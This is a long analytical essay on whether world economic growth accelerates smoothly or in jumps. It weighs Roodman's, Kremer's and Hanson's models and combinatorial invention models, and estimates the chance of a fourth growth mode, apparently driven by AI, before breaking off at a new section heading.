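The research group AI Impacts tests for sudden accelerations without fitting a curve. It checks whether world output has ever doubled in some number of years, *n*, without first having doubled within a period of 4*n* years. This should not happen under smooth acceleration, because each doubling is only somewhat faster than the last, but a sharp jump could produce a fast doubling with no moderately fast one before it.

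In Roodman's series, this happened twice, both times early in the farming era. World product doubled in the six thousand years or so after 10,000 BC, having grown by only about a quarter in the previous twenty-four thousand. It then doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, after rising by about 60% in the preceding four thousand years. The second case depends on Kremer's guess of 14 million people in 3000 BC and disappears if there were only 10 million. The first is harder to dismiss, though it depends on estimates of ice-age population that are little better than guesses.

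Industry passes the test. World product doubled in about 63 years from 1820, after doubling in the previous 220 years. For each later doubling, too, the one before it took less than four times as long. Worldwide, there was therefore some warning of industry, but apparently none of farming.

This is a good reason to treat the two cases differently, but the test is lenient, because growth could nearly quadruple from one doubling to the next and still pass. In Roodman's series, two successive doublings took about 100 and 33 years, and the second ended in 1904. With *B* = 0.55, the doubling after a 100-year doubling should take 68 years.

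### The acceleration stopped

World growth has slowed since the 1960s. The table uses Roodman's figures.

| Period | World product, growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1960–1970 | 5.0% |
| 1970–1980 | 3.8% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.1% |
| 1990–2000 | 3.1% |
| 2000–2010 | 3.9% |
| 2010–2019 | 3.6% |

World product doubled in the 15 years to 1977, then again in 23 years and again in 19. If *B* were 0.55, the last two doublings would have taken about 10 and 7 years, and by 2019 the world economy would have been growing by about 7% a year, twice as fast as it was.

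The predicted date of infinity has also moved later as new data have arrived. Roodman's median date was 2031 with data up to 2000, and 2047 with data up to 2019. For population alone, his date is 2175, a century and a half later than von Foerster's.

Slower population growth accounts for a little over half of the fall in world economic growth between the 1960s and the 2010s, and slower growth in income per person for the rest. In Kremer's mechanism, more output meant more people and therefore more ideas, but as people became richer they began to have smaller families, which broke the loop. This explains why acceleration stopped, but it also means that the old equation no longer describes the world economy.

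Roodman notes that earlier slowdowns ended in new bursts of innovation, so the present one might be only a pause. World product grew very slowly for most of the first millennium and then sped up again. But the economy did not double in those thousand years, whereas it has grown eightfold since the early 1960s without lasting acceleration. If the economy's size drives its growth, the recent slowdown is much stronger evidence against the theory than the earlier one.

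The slowdown does not fully support Hanson either, since growth should still be rising under his preferred fit. A single step up to a steady rate of 3 or 4% describes the last fifty years better than his fit or continuous acceleration does.

### What the data can and cannot separate

The record rules out constant growth since 10,000 BC, even if one doubts the individual estimates. It is also strong evidence against the view that a single equation with *B* around 0.55 has described growth throughout and still does. Growth was faster than that equation predicts in the nineteenth century and has been slower in the last few decades, and the figures for these periods are the best available.

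The pattern of growth before 1500 is much less certain. Steady growth after the spread of farming fits Kremer's numbers somewhat better than smooth acceleration does, but acceleration with enough random variation also fits. Garfinkel thinks growth in the earlier eras was most likely irregular, with a rough upper limit on its rate. If so, Hanson's steady modes are as much a simplification as Roodman's curve.

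Both views can also be partly right. Christiano suggests that farmers may have been a small, fast-growing group that came to dominate the world total, like the new sector in Hanson's sum. The total could then bend sharply even though each group grew smoothly. He finds this plausible for farming but much less so for industry, where he thinks historians have too many explanations for any one to be convincing.

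Better population figures would help, but perhaps less than hoped, because the world has only one history and a law with enough randomness can fit almost any single history. Roodman considered using separate regions as independent tests but gave up, because the figures for the Americas before 1500 are too few and uncertain, and those for Europe and Asia already make up most of the world total.

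## Why lasting accelerations are rare

Farming and industry are the only accelerations that stand out clearly in the record, and the arrival of humans is a more doubtful third. Two of the proposed explanations, that small gains average out and that fast-growing sectors run into limits, explain only why most changes don't alter the growth rate. Explanations based on thresholds, the spread of innovations or combinations of existing goods are also meant to explain why a few changes did.

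| | Humans | Farming | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up | About 150-fold, on a doubtful comparison | About 250-fold | About 50-fold so far |
| Separate beginnings | One, as far as anyone knows | At least six | One |
| Time the change took | Unknown | Thousands of years | Two centuries or more |
| Doublings of the economy in the era that followed | 9 | 7 | 10 by 2008 |

The count of doublings is Hanson's own, from *Economics Of The Singularity* in IEEE Spectrum. In his 2013 blog post *A History Of Foom*, he notes that many things changed at about the same time in each case, which makes it hard to tell which change set off the others. The three cases have little else in common, so any explanation that covers them all has to be very general, and a general explanation is easy to fit to so few cases.

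### Many small gains

Hanson argues that in a machine with thousands of parts, even a spectacular improvement in one part usually improves the whole only a little, and further improvements to that part help less and less. The world economy has more parts than any machine, so he expects it to improve more smoothly than any machine does. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he reads the research as showing that innovation is mostly "lots of little things", with a few bigger ones.

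Suppose innovations arrive independently of one another and together add an average of 3% a year to world product. The table shows how much growth varies by chance (one standard deviation), depending on the size of each innovation.

| Innovations per year | Gain from each | Variation in one year's growth | Variation in a 25-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.001% | 0.05 points | 0.01 points |
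| 30 | 0.1% | 0.5 points | 0.1 points |
| 3 | 1% | 1.7 points | 0.35 points |
| 0.3 | 10% | 5.5 points | 1.1 points |

If 3,000 small gains a year produce average growth of 3%, growth stays between 2.9% and 3.1% in nine years out of ten. An invention worth a thousand of these gains would raise growth to 4% for one year, and growth would return to 3% the next. Averaging smooths growth just as well in a slow economy, because doubling output takes the same number of gains. If each gain is 0.1%, it takes about 700, whether they arrive over 20 years or 230,000.

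If this were the whole explanation, there would be practically no transitions. For growth to reach 6% by chance in even one year, 6,000 of the small innovations would have to arrive instead of the expected 3,000, and the standard deviation is only 55.

A single invention that visibly moved world output would be evidence against the idea that growth is the sum of many small innovations. Hanson found none in Maddison's figures for 1950 to 2003, and he describes growth in that period as relatively steady. But in the same figures, growth fell from 4.9% a year before 1973 to 3.0% in the following 25 years. Even if every innovation were worth 1% of world product, chance would almost never produce so large a fall. Something must have affected much of the economy at once, such as the end of post-war rebuilding or slower population growth.

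Gains also average out only if they are independent. If the 3,000 small gains in the first row came in groups of a hundred, because the gains in each group depended on the same railway or the same cheap coal, they would vary as much as the 30 larger gains in the second row. And averaging does not explain why the rate should settle at 3%, or any other figure, as the economy grows.

Averaging is based on research about innovation in general, and was not fitted to the three cases. So it is the most trustworthy of the five as an explanation of why accelerations are rare, but it cannot explain why any happened.

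### Sectors that outgrow their economy

A single sector can grow much faster than the economy for decades without changing overall growth much. Take a sector that makes up 1% of spending and raises its output by 40% a year, while everything else grows 3%. Growth of the whole economy is then

3% + 37% × the sector's share of spending

What happens next depends on the sector's prices, measured against other prices:

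| Year | Share of spending, steady prices | Overall growth, steady prices | Overall growth, prices fall 26% a year | Overall growth, prices fall 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 3.4% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 18% | 9.6% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 50% | 22% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| 20 | 82% | 33% | 3.4% | 3.1% |

A sector that starts at 1% of the economy and increases its output 40% a year would make up most of the economy within a generation if its prices held steady. If its prices fell 26% a year, customers would keep spending 1% of their money on it, and it would never add more than about 0.4 percentage points to annual growth. If prices fell any faster, its contribution would shrink, even though its output would rise more than 800-fold in twenty years.

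Prices fall because people want only so much of one thing. In Hanson's example of the personal computer, computing power per dollar doubled every couple of years, so its price fell about 29% a year, but people using word processors and spreadsheets noticed only small improvements. A fast-growing sector can also run short of the workers, energy and materials it buys from the rest of the economy. British cotton output grew about 7% a year between 1770 and 1815, but total British output never grew by as much as 3%.

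The supply of savings may be another limit. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, argues that technology determines how much people could profitably invest, while impatience limits how much they are willing to save. In this theory, better technology speeds up growth only modestly until returns are so high that the world's total wealth becomes the limit. It has only two growth modes, slow and fast, and Hanson places the change between them in the future, so the theory can't explain a series of past jumps.

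In Hanson's reading, a new growth mode begins when a sector escapes such limits. Farming fits well. A farming village ate its own harvest, saved its own seed and raised its own workers, so it did not need foragers as customers or suppliers and could keep growing until it ran out of land. Hanson notes that farming populations seem to have grown exponentially for several millennia before they dominated the world total. Industry had to buy its food from farms and sell them much of what it made, which may be why its transition was more gradual. The arrival of humans fits only by analogy, since other animals were not an economy that humans could outgrow.

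If this explanation is right, a transition should be visible in advance. At 40% growth and steady prices, a sector takes 15 years to go from 1% of the economy to half, so anyone measuring it could work out when the transition would come. If total growth jumped and no sector had already been growing at the new pace, that would count against the explanation. For the industrial transition, the best candidate Hanson found was scientific journals, whose own growth sped up around 1750. He arrived at this explanation after fitting his curves, but the limits on ordinary sectors follow from arithmetic, however many jumps there were.

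### Thresholds and luck

If faster growth was possible all along, something must have prevented it earlier. Hanson suggests that a new mode of growth may need an economy of some minimum size, density or level of technology.

*Spread of the cycles* (Lenton and Scheffer, 2023) describes such a threshold for farming. Suppose an hour's foraging in a valley yields 3,000 calories when 50 people live there but only 2,000 when there are 100, because they have to search further for food. An hour's farming yields 2,000 calories as long as there is spare land. Nobody gains by farming until there are more than 100 people. Some then start to plant, but they can still go back to foraging if numbers fall. Farming lets the population grow, and once the valley holds more people than wild food could support, they would starve if they went back, so a small increase in density has led to a permanent change.

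Comparisons of pre-industrial societies give this idea some support. According to Lenton and Scheffer, technology and population reinforced each other among farmers, but there is no evidence that they did so among foragers. Even among farmers, the estimated feedback strength is only about 0.25. If that figure has its usual meaning in engineering, each increase leads to a further one a quarter as large, so an initial gain of 1% levels off at about 1.33% instead of leading to runaway growth.

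Lenton and Scheffer count fire, farming, complex states and industry as revolutions, and describe existing hypotheses for each without trying to test them. Threshold explanations are easy to produce after the fact, because whatever density or technology people had when a transition began can be called the threshold. To make a real prediction, someone would have to measure the threshold in one region and use it to date the transition in another.

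Hanson also mentions a version in which the discovery of a faster mode depends on luck instead of a threshold. Each year's chance of discovery is proportional to the size of the economy, so the size at which it happens can be predicted, but only very roughly. In an exponentially growing economy, the middle 80% of possible discovery dates spans about 4.5 doublings, which is a million years for foragers and 4,000 years for farmers.

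We can check the luck version by adding up all the years that people have lived. Foragers lived a total of about 1.3 trillion years before 10,000 BC, by Hanson's figures, and people lived about 0.8 trillion years between then and 1800, by Kremer's. If every year of human life carried the same small chance of finding the next mode, we would expect the two totals to be similar, and they are. But two waiting times governed by chance alone would be this close about a quarter of the time, and we have no reason to expect that farming and industry were equally hard to discover.

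Farming was invented independently six to ten or more times, according to Lenton and Scheffer, which is strong evidence against pure luck. People lived a total of only about 60 billion person-years between 10,000 BC and 2000 BC, so at one discovery per 1.3 trillion person-years we would expect about 0.04 inventions. Something, most likely the steadier climate, must have made farming easier to start in many places at once. The simplest size threshold does not easily explain industry, which began in Britain rather than in China's far larger economy.

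### Better ways to spread innovations

Hanson uses the term "meta-innovation" for an improvement in how people try out new things and pass on the better ones. In a 2022 post on Overcoming Bias, he argues that growth within an era is steady because ordinary innovation comes in many small lumps. Meta-innovation, he says, has come almost entirely in four huge lumps: natural selection, human culture, farming and industry. Because growth was steady in between, he infers that there was almost no net meta-innovation at other times.

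*A History Of Foom* suggests that all four lumps came from better ways to spread innovations, not better ways to create them. For humans, it identifies the key change as reliable copying of other people's behaviour, the basis of cumulative culture. Chimpanzees copy better than most animals, but not well enough for their culture to keep growing.

For farming, Hanson emphasises trade in seeds and animals. A forager who wanted a better way to hunt had to watch someone do it and copy the details. A farmer could instead get hold of better seed, which worked in many places without much instruction. Settled farmers were also easier for traders to find and could own heavier goods. By 2022 Hanson was describing the change somewhat differently, saying that denser, more settled populations had joined separate local networks of travel, trade and conquest into one.

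Hanson credits the industrial acceleration to networks of specialists. In his 2013 post, these networks began with British farmers who ran small trials and shared the results, through journals and meetings, with others who had similar crops and soils. Specialists then did the same for machines, which depend even less on local conditions. In his 2022 post, he gives more weight to European science, whose experts used mathematics and Latin to share techniques over long distances. He says he is least sure of his explanation for this acceleration.

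A connected network could explain why a gradual rise in density had a sudden effect. *The Growth Groove Game* had noted that some foragers traded over long distances, and some lived in dense, settled groups at rich fisheries, so trade and density could be the key to farming only if there was a threshold. Random networks have such a threshold. If villages average fewer than one link each, news from any village reaches only a small cluster. At an average of 1.5 links, the largest cluster contains 58% of villages, and at two links it contains 80%. A jump should then come when trade first connects most people. However, people took up farming separately in the Americas and in Eurasia, which did not trade with each other, so each region would have needed its own network to pass the threshold.

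Spreading improvements faster does not necessarily raise the long-run growth rate. Suppose farmers create improvements worth 0.08% a year, and each takes 1,000 years to reach everyone. If the delay falls to 100 years, the world catches up on 900 years' worth of improvements and becomes about twice as rich. Growth then returns to 0.08%, because people are still creating improvements at the old pace. This is a level effect, in the sense used for printing and potatoes.

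Better spreading of ideas changes the growth rate only if it leads people to create more improvements or lose fewer. It leads them to create more if each improvement gives the next inventor something to build on. If each round of improvement adds 10% to output, growth of 0.08% a year means a round every 120 years, and growth of 3% means one every three years. Journals and specialist societies could plausibly have shortened the gap between rounds that much. Foraging growth of 0.0003% a year would mean a round every 32,000 years, far longer than people on foot would need to carry a useful idea across a continent. So slow spreading can't be the main reason forager economies grew so slowly. Foragers must also have lost many improvements or made very few.

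A commenter on Hanson's 2022 post raises the related objection that creating and spreading innovations are tied together. Natural selection both produces variations and spreads the successful ones, and people who copy a technique often change it. The commenter also proposes better coordination as a third source of growth, citing villages, states and markets. The objection is good, and it makes Hanson's theory more plausible but less distinctive, because almost any large change in how people live affects how they create, share or organise.

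The theory does not predict when a transition will come, since nobody knows when the next way of spreading ideas will appear. The best evidence against it is that writing, printing and electronic communication each helped ideas spread much better without a visible jump in growth. Hanson replies that these improvements were necessary but not sufficient. He may be right, but unless he can say beforehand which improvements are sufficient, very little could refute him. Radiocarbon dates also suggest that forager populations in Wyoming and Australia grew about as fast as those of early farmers, without any trade in domesticated seeds or animals, which is another difficulty for the theory.

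Hanson proposed these causes after estimating the growth rates, and he has revised them since. Most British farming societies also date from the eighteenth century or later, while productivity in England seems to have started growing around 1600, so the societies fit the later stages of the industrial acceleration better than its beginning.

### One unchanging process

*A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, 2018) argues that the industrial revolution needs no special cause. On this account, people have invented things in the same way for at least 200,000 years, by modifying a good or combining several, as when somebody put an engine on a glider. The number of possible combinations rises much faster than the number of goods. Ten kinds of goods form 210 different sets of four, while a hundred kinds form 3.9 million.

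In their model, if *M* is the number of kinds of goods, the number of new kinds in each period is

P × (α₁ × M + α₂ × pairs + α₃ × triples + α₄ × sets of four)

*P* is the overall chance of success, and the α's get smaller as more goods are combined. All of these values stay fixed over time. The number of goods hardly seems to change for a long time, and then it explodes.

*The TAP equation* (Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues, 2022) calculates how long the wait lasts in a version that allows combinations of any size. TAP stands for "theory of the adjacent possible", Stuart Kauffman's idea that what people can make next depends on what already exists. In this version, each new item at least halves the wait for the next one.

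| Items at the start | Chance that a combination succeeds | Items lost per step | Steps until the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 | None | 85 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 94 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1% | Never |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | None | 7,800 |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | None | 20 |

The model therefore predicts a takeoff, but its date depends almost entirely on numbers that nobody has measured. If goods disappear fast enough, the takeoff may not happen at all. *Explaining Technology* (Koppl, Cazzolla Gatti and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless calls the industrial takeoff inevitable once the process had begun, which was at least two thousand years ago.

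The 2018 paper fits the model to world output from AD 1 to 2015, using nine adjustable or assumed numbers. Output in the model depends on the number of kinds of goods, on capital and on population, and Koppl and colleagues took population from historical estimates instead of deriving it. Output before 1800 grew mostly because population did, so much of the model's good fit for those centuries comes from the population data. The length of a period is also unclear. With the published numbers and 50 kinds of goods at the start, the explosion comes after about 60 periods, so each would have to last about a generation. But capital in the model wears out at 6% per period, which looks like a yearly rate.

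In *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps*, the economist Arthur Diamond (2026) calls the exercise curve-fitting. He objects that the only evidence for setting *P* at 0.0006 is the resulting fit, and that the model combines at most four goods, although even a pencil has five main components. He also points out that output can rise without more variety. Henry Ford's assembly line made huge numbers of identical cars, and the iPhone replaced several devices. The 2023 version of the model also covers American patents from 1835 to 2010, but Diamond notes that it needs the same limit of four there.

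Diamond also complains that the model can't explain why industry began in England. Koppl and colleagues accept that the location was largely accidental. They agree that rulers who seize property lower *P*, and tell the Roman story of an emperor who killed the inventor of unbreakable glass to protect the value of his gold. They think even a very low *P* only delays the takeoff. That is true if *P* stays above zero and goods are not lost too quickly, but a historian would still want to explain a delay of several thousand years.

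Growth after the takeoff is a better test of the model. If combinations contain at most four items, the growth rate of *M* eventually rises with the cube of *M*, which is hyperbolic growth with a *B* of 3. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) similarly finds that the version without a limit reaches infinity at a finite date when time is continuous. World growth should therefore have kept accelerating, but it has slowed since the 1960s. Koppl and colleagues say that the model would stop applying when it reaches infinity, but this does not explain a slowdown that began long before any such point.

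A broader worry is that the equation fits too many things. *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work* (2022) reports that it roughly describes the growing complexity of molecules since the big bang, of living species and of human tools, and treats this as evidence that the equation captures something fundamental. The fits could equally mean that a curve with a long flat part, a steep end and several adjustable numbers is easy to match to anything that has grown a lot recently.

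Koppl and colleagues designed the model to explain industry, and it has no separate jump for farming. A variant by Cortês and colleagues comes closer to Hanson's picture. In it, most new items come from modifying a single existing one, and successful combinations are very rare. The number of items grows at a steady 1% per step for about 200 steps, then explodes with almost no warning. An unchanging process can therefore produce a steady growth mode followed by a sudden acceleration. To produce farming and then industry, though, the first explosion would have to settle into a new steady rate, and nothing in the equation makes that happen. Cortês and colleagues suggest that a shortage of inventors might slow the process, but they left that version for later work.

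## How likely a fourth acceleration is, judged from the record

Farming and industry each brought an acceleration in the past two million years or so. If every century were equally likely to bring one, the chance for the next century would be about 0.01%. But world output doubled only about 26 times in that period, by Hanson's 2008 count. If every doubling were equally likely to bring one, and output doubles every 15 years, the chance would be about 40% per century.

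The table repeats the calculation with other units. It leaves out the arrival of humans, because Hanson's series for world product begins there.

| What one counts | Two accelerations in | Chance in the next century |
|---|---|---|
| Years since 2,000,000 BC | 2 million | 0.01% |
| Years since 10,000 BC | 12,000 | 1.7% |
| Years of human life | 2.7 trillion | about 50% |
| Doublings of output, one every 15 years | 26 | about 40% |
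| Doublings of output, at 3% growth a year | 26 | just under 30% |
| Major inventions, if there have been 1,000 | 1,000 | about 45%, if the century brings 300 |

The 3% is the world economy's average growth rate since 1900, as given in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021). The row for human life uses an assumed average population of 9.5 billion over the next century. The numbers of inventions are made up because there is no agreed list.

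### What each count assumes

The easiest assumption to reject is that an acceleration is equally likely in every year. Both accelerations came in the last 12,000 years, which is 0.6% of the period. Under a constant chance per year, the odds against that would have been about 28,000 to 1. The proposed explanations for why accelerations are rare don't support a constant chance either, because they all make accelerations depend on what people know, make or pass on. There are far more opportunities for that in a year with eight billion people than in a year with ten thousand.

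Counting from 10,000 BC raises the chance to 1.7%, but the only reason to choose that date is that farming began then. Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, which presents a method for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, lets the forecaster choose the starting date and the definition of a trial. Depending on those two choices, the estimate here ranges from one in ten thousand to about one in two.

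A constant chance per doubling fits the threshold explanation best. If a faster kind of growth needs an economy of some minimum size, and nobody knows that size even to within a factor of a thousand, each doubling is about as likely as the next to cross the threshold. In Hanson's luck version, the chance per *year* is proportional to the size of the economy, so each doubling is about twice as likely to bring the discovery as the one before it.

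The argument that small gains average out supports counting inventions. Almost every invention so far has failed to change the growth rate, so the starting probability that one particular machine will change it should be very low. The chance that *some* invention will do so within a century can still be high, as the last row of the table shows.

The count also depends on which inventions one compares. In a 2022 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson looks at large improvements in how people try out and spread innovations. He says that human culture, farming and science raised the growth rate and that language, writing and computing did not. That is three out of six instead of two out of a thousand, though he already knew the result when he sorted them.

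Breaks in productivity growth are much smaller than Hanson's jumps, and more common. Philippon estimates the chance of a break at 0.5 to 1% per year, which works out to a 39 to 63% chance of at least one per century. The Roots of Progress argues that this random, fixed yearly chance is unsatisfying because it doesn't explain why growth has sped up over the long term.

### Hanson's forecast of the next mode

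Hanson goes further than counting. He assumes that the length of each growth mode, measured in doublings, and the speed-up at its end are random draws from distributions that never change. Each past mode then supplies a sample of what the present one might do. The May 2000 version of Hanson's paper works this out for both of his fits:

| What is assumed to repeat | Dates for the next transition | The same, from brain growth | New doubling time |
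|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per mode, four-term sum | 1963, 2032, 2066 | 2162 | 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years |
| Growth of output per mode, CES fit | 1976, 1996 | 2072 | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks |
| Growth of the leading sector while it leads, CES fit | 2067, 2075 | 2120 | as above |

Three of the ten dates had already passed when he wrote. He preferred the CES fit and called its doubling times "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate", but the precision comes from choosing that fit. The four-term sum, which forecast both the twentieth century and the years since more accurately, allows a doubling time of four years, an acceleration of only about fourfold.

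Hanson admitted that the forecast looked fantastic, but replied that a similar forecast made before farming or industry would have looked just as fantastic and would have been right. This is a good reason not to dismiss the forecast for sounding absurd, but it is not evidence that the forecast is correct.

Hanson's confidence and his numbers have both changed. In May 2000 he wrote that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century. In the later version that Cold Takes quotes, it "could see" one, and in the abstract of December 2000 he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode. He was bolder in a 2004 essay, which survives in a mailing-list post, Finney (2004), in *Robin Hanson*. There he wrote of a "remarkable consistency" in past transitions.

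| Forecast | When the next mode arrives | Its doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| June 1998, Hanson's first announcement | Within about 50 years | One month to four years |
| May 2000, Hanson's paper | Within a century | Perhaps as short as two weeks |
| 2004, the essay in Finney's post | Within about 70 years | 7 to 16 days |
| 2008, IEEE Spectrum | "Already overdue", or around 2075 | A week to a month |
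| 2022, Overcoming Bias | Within about 150 years | A few weeks to a few months |
| 2023 | Within the next few centuries | A few months or less |

He first expected the change by about 2050 at the latest. He moved that date to about 2170 in 2022, and later still in 2023. Part of the delay comes from slower growth. In 2004 he allowed seven more doublings of ten years each, and in 2022 he allowed ten of fifteen years each. At 3% a year, ten doublings would take about 235 years, which is closer to what he wrote in 2023.

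In the same month as his first forecast, Hanson used a different method, based on his theory of savings and investment, to put the change to fast growth "roughly another century and a half" away. That date is a hundred years later than the one in his first forecast.

The expected doubling time got longer for a more technical reason. In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson takes an economy that doubles in about 15 years, speeds it up 60 to 250 times and gets a doubling time of a week to a month, but those numbers give three weeks to three months. A week to a month is roughly what follows from the six-year doubling time in his CES fit, a rate of doubling the world economy has never reached. The 2022 range is correct for a 15-year doubling time. If the economy grew 3% a year and sped up 50 to 250 times, the new doubling time would be between one and six months.

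This also affects how much warning there would be. In the 2004 essay, growth goes from a barely noticeable 8% in 2042 to 500% in 2046. That scenario combines a doubling time of days with a transition as gradual, in CES terms, as the industrial one. By the formula for the CES power, the middle 80% of such a transition takes about three years if the new doubling time is 2.3 weeks, and about 17 years if it is three months. In 2022, Hanson still allowed only about a decade, although his slower new mode should have come with a slower transition.

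### Is another one overdue?

If the chance of a transition is the same at every doubling of output, a transition can never be overdue. The probability of one within the next ten doublings would be about 55%, whether industry had already doubled output twice or twenty times. Hanson's forecast for 2022, that another jump *will* come within about ten doublings, requires growth modes to have a typical lifespan, so that the chance of a transition rises as a mode nears the end of it.

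The evidence that growth eras have a typical lifespan is that the hunting era lasted nine doublings and the farming era seven. If eras ended at random, with the same average length but no typical one, two of them would be at least this close in length about one time in eight, so the match is mildly suggestive. But the industrial era has now lasted about 11 doublings by the same count, which makes the lifespan look less regular.

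The count of doublings in each mode is uncertain. DeLong's adjustment for new kinds of goods adds two doublings to industry and none to the earlier modes. Without those two, output had doubled eight times under industry by 2008, which is between the figures for farming and hunting, so a fourth acceleration was not overdue. If hunting began with a hundred thousand people instead of ten thousand, it lasted little more than five doublings.

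Hanson also uses the growth of animal brains, which doubled 16 times before humans appeared. His date of around 2075 in the IEEE Spectrum article comes from this evidence, which also widens the range for past growth modes to the "seven to twenty" doublings in his 2022 post. But brain growth is not growth in economic output, and the count of 16 starts when animals became common in the fossil record, so an earlier or later starting point would have changed it.

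### How wide the range should be

Even if the chance per doubling is constant, two accelerations are too few to measure it well. A standard tool for small samples is Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession. Cut the Knot's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* explains that after *s* successes in *n* trials, one estimates the chance of success as (s + 1)/(n + 2) instead of s/n, so a few early failures do not produce an estimate of zero.

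Treating each growth mode as a trial gives a worthless estimate of the chance that a faster mode will replace industry. Faster modes replaced both hunting and farming, which makes two successes in two trials and gives a chance of 3/4. But we only call a mode finished when a faster one has replaced it, so every finished mode is a success by definition.

Doublings avoid that problem, but the answer from Laplace's rule changes with the length of time one calls a trial. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, propose a modification that removes this dependence. After *s* accelerations in *n* doublings, the chance of none in the next *m* doublings is

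(n / (n + m))ˢ

World output has doubled about once more since 2008, so *n* is now 27. A century of 3% growth contains about 4.3 doublings. The chance of no acceleration is then about (27/31.3)², or 75%, so the chance of at least one is about 25%.

That 25% averages over many possible rates, some much lower and some much higher. The last column of the table gives the range that has a 90% probability of containing the true chance, assuming we initially considered a rate of one in a hundred doublings as plausible as one in ten.

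| Accelerations counted | Doublings | Average estimate per century | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry only, since 10,000 BC | 18 | 19% | 1 to 51% |
| Farming and industry | 27 | 25% | 5 to 53% |
| The same plus the arrival of humans, with brain growth before it | 43 | 25% | 8 to 46% |

Adding the arrival of humans hardly changes the average, since it brings one more acceleration and 16 more doublings. It narrows the range a little, but only if one accepts brain size as the same kind of quantity as output. All these ranges also depend on the per-doubling model, and they would be wider if one gave some weight to other models, as one should.

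The size of the next jump is even harder to estimate. The usual formula for predicting one more value from a small sample, applied to the logarithms of the three speed-ups of about 150, 250 and 50, gives a 90% range from 8-fold to 2,000-fold. From today's growth rate, that would mean a doubling time between about four days and almost three years. If we drop the speed-up that compares people to brains, the range runs from a sixtyfold slowdown to a 700,000-fold speed-up, because the two remaining values are almost no help in predicting a third without some theory of where they come from.

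Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* reaches a much milder forecast than Hanson's from the same three eras. It puts annual growth below 0.01% for foragers, below 1% for farmers and in single digits since industrialization. A fourth age would bring double-digit growth and a doubling time of years if the number of digits kept rising in this way. Hanson extrapolates the ratios between growth rates instead, and his multiples would raise growth of 3% to well past 100% a year.

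### Would the next transition resemble the last ones?

Hanson's method can be tested on the transition from farming to industry. A farmer in 1500 who knew the history of world output up to then would have had one earlier transition to go by, which came after nine doublings and made growth about 250 times faster. He would have expected that the next transition would come after nine doublings of farming, around the year 3300, and that output would then double every three or four years. Industry came some 1,500 years sooner, an error of two doublings, which isn't bad for a forecast from a single case. But output now takes about 20 years to double, so the growth rate he expected would have been about five times too high.

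He would have been right that growth could accelerate again, which most people in 1500 had no reason to expect. Holden Karnofsky uses the record in roughly this way in Cold Takes. He sees no very strong reason to think growth modes follow any pattern in their timing or speed, and calls Hanson's extrapolation "merely a best guess" for the case where they do. But he thinks either account of history, whether separate modes or continuous acceleration, answers the objection that a growth explosion would break a long pattern of constant growth. That seems right, since growth has been constant at today's rate for only a century or two.

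The causes of past transitions give little support to the stronger claim that they should recur on schedule. If people took up farming when they did mainly because the climate steadied, the nine doublings before it depended on how long the ice age lasted and how fast foragers multiplied, and can't be used to predict how long an industrial economy should last. Farming and industry would have separate causes, and the similar number of doublings before each would be a coincidence.

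In another essay, Hanson had concluded that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even very widely useful technologies such as the computer, so a single new technology was unlikely to push it quickly into very fast growth. Finney asked how this fitted with Hanson's forecast that some computer technology would do just that. Hanson could answer that the previous transitions overcame the same obstacle, but they had centuries or millennia to do so, while his forecast allows a few years.

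He also chose the pattern after seeing the data, including what to hold constant from one mode to the next. The ten sample dates in his 2000 paper run from 1963 to 2162, so he could have published a forecast for almost any part of the next century and a half with equal justification. A forecast made this way can still come true, but the number of doublings per mode would be much better evidence if someone had proposed measuring it before the industrial revolution and then used it to predict the revolution's date correctly.

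Finally, a faster growth mode may not exist. Hanson thinks economic growth must eventually meet limits. In Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years*, he expects the discovery of physically useful improvements to become "astronomically slower" at some point, even though the number of possible designs is practically infinite. Limits that distant would not prevent another jump, but the faster growth would not last long. Hanson points out that even if output doubled only every two years, it would grow a millionfold in forty years.

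A nearer limit on growth would matter more. To double every month, an economy would have to build as much each month as already exists, including its mines, power stations and factories. Duckweed can double in a few days, so fast copying is physically possible, but duckweed is a simple plant and stops growing when it has covered the pond. Past accelerations cannot show whether a whole economy could copy itself that fast. For someone who gives even odds that a much faster growth mode is impossible, the estimate of 25% per century falls by roughly half.

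## Whether one new factor could be enough: the case of AI

Writing, printing and computers left no lasting mark on the growth rate that anyone can find in the record, so it is natural to expect the same of artificial intelligence. The argument has three lines:

1. Almost no innovation has raised the long-run growth rate of world product.
2. AI is an innovation.
3. So AI probably will not raise it.

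The first premise is true. If there have been a thousand major inventions and two of them brought lasting accelerations, an invention picked at random has a 0.2% chance of being one of those two. But the conclusion follows only if we can treat AI like an invention picked at random, and we know more about AI than that it is a major invention.

Suppose farming and industry shared some feature that only ten of the other 998 inventions had. Two of the twelve inventions with that feature raised the growth rate, so a new invention with the same feature has about a 17% chance of doing so, more than eighty times the starting figure. Choosing the feature is hard because any two events have dozens of things in common, most of them irrelevant to growth. There should be a reason, independent of these two cases, for thinking the feature matters.

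The second premise depends on what one counts as an innovation. Farming involved hundreds of crops, animals and tools, and industry involved thousands of machines. AI is also many inventions, so it is misleading to compare it with the printing press alone. If we count families of inventions instead, and there have been twenty, two successes give a chance of 10%. A sceptic can reply that AI belongs to the computing family, which has not raised growth in about seventy years. Neither way of counting is wrong, so we can't settle the question by counting.

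### The last step and the steps before it

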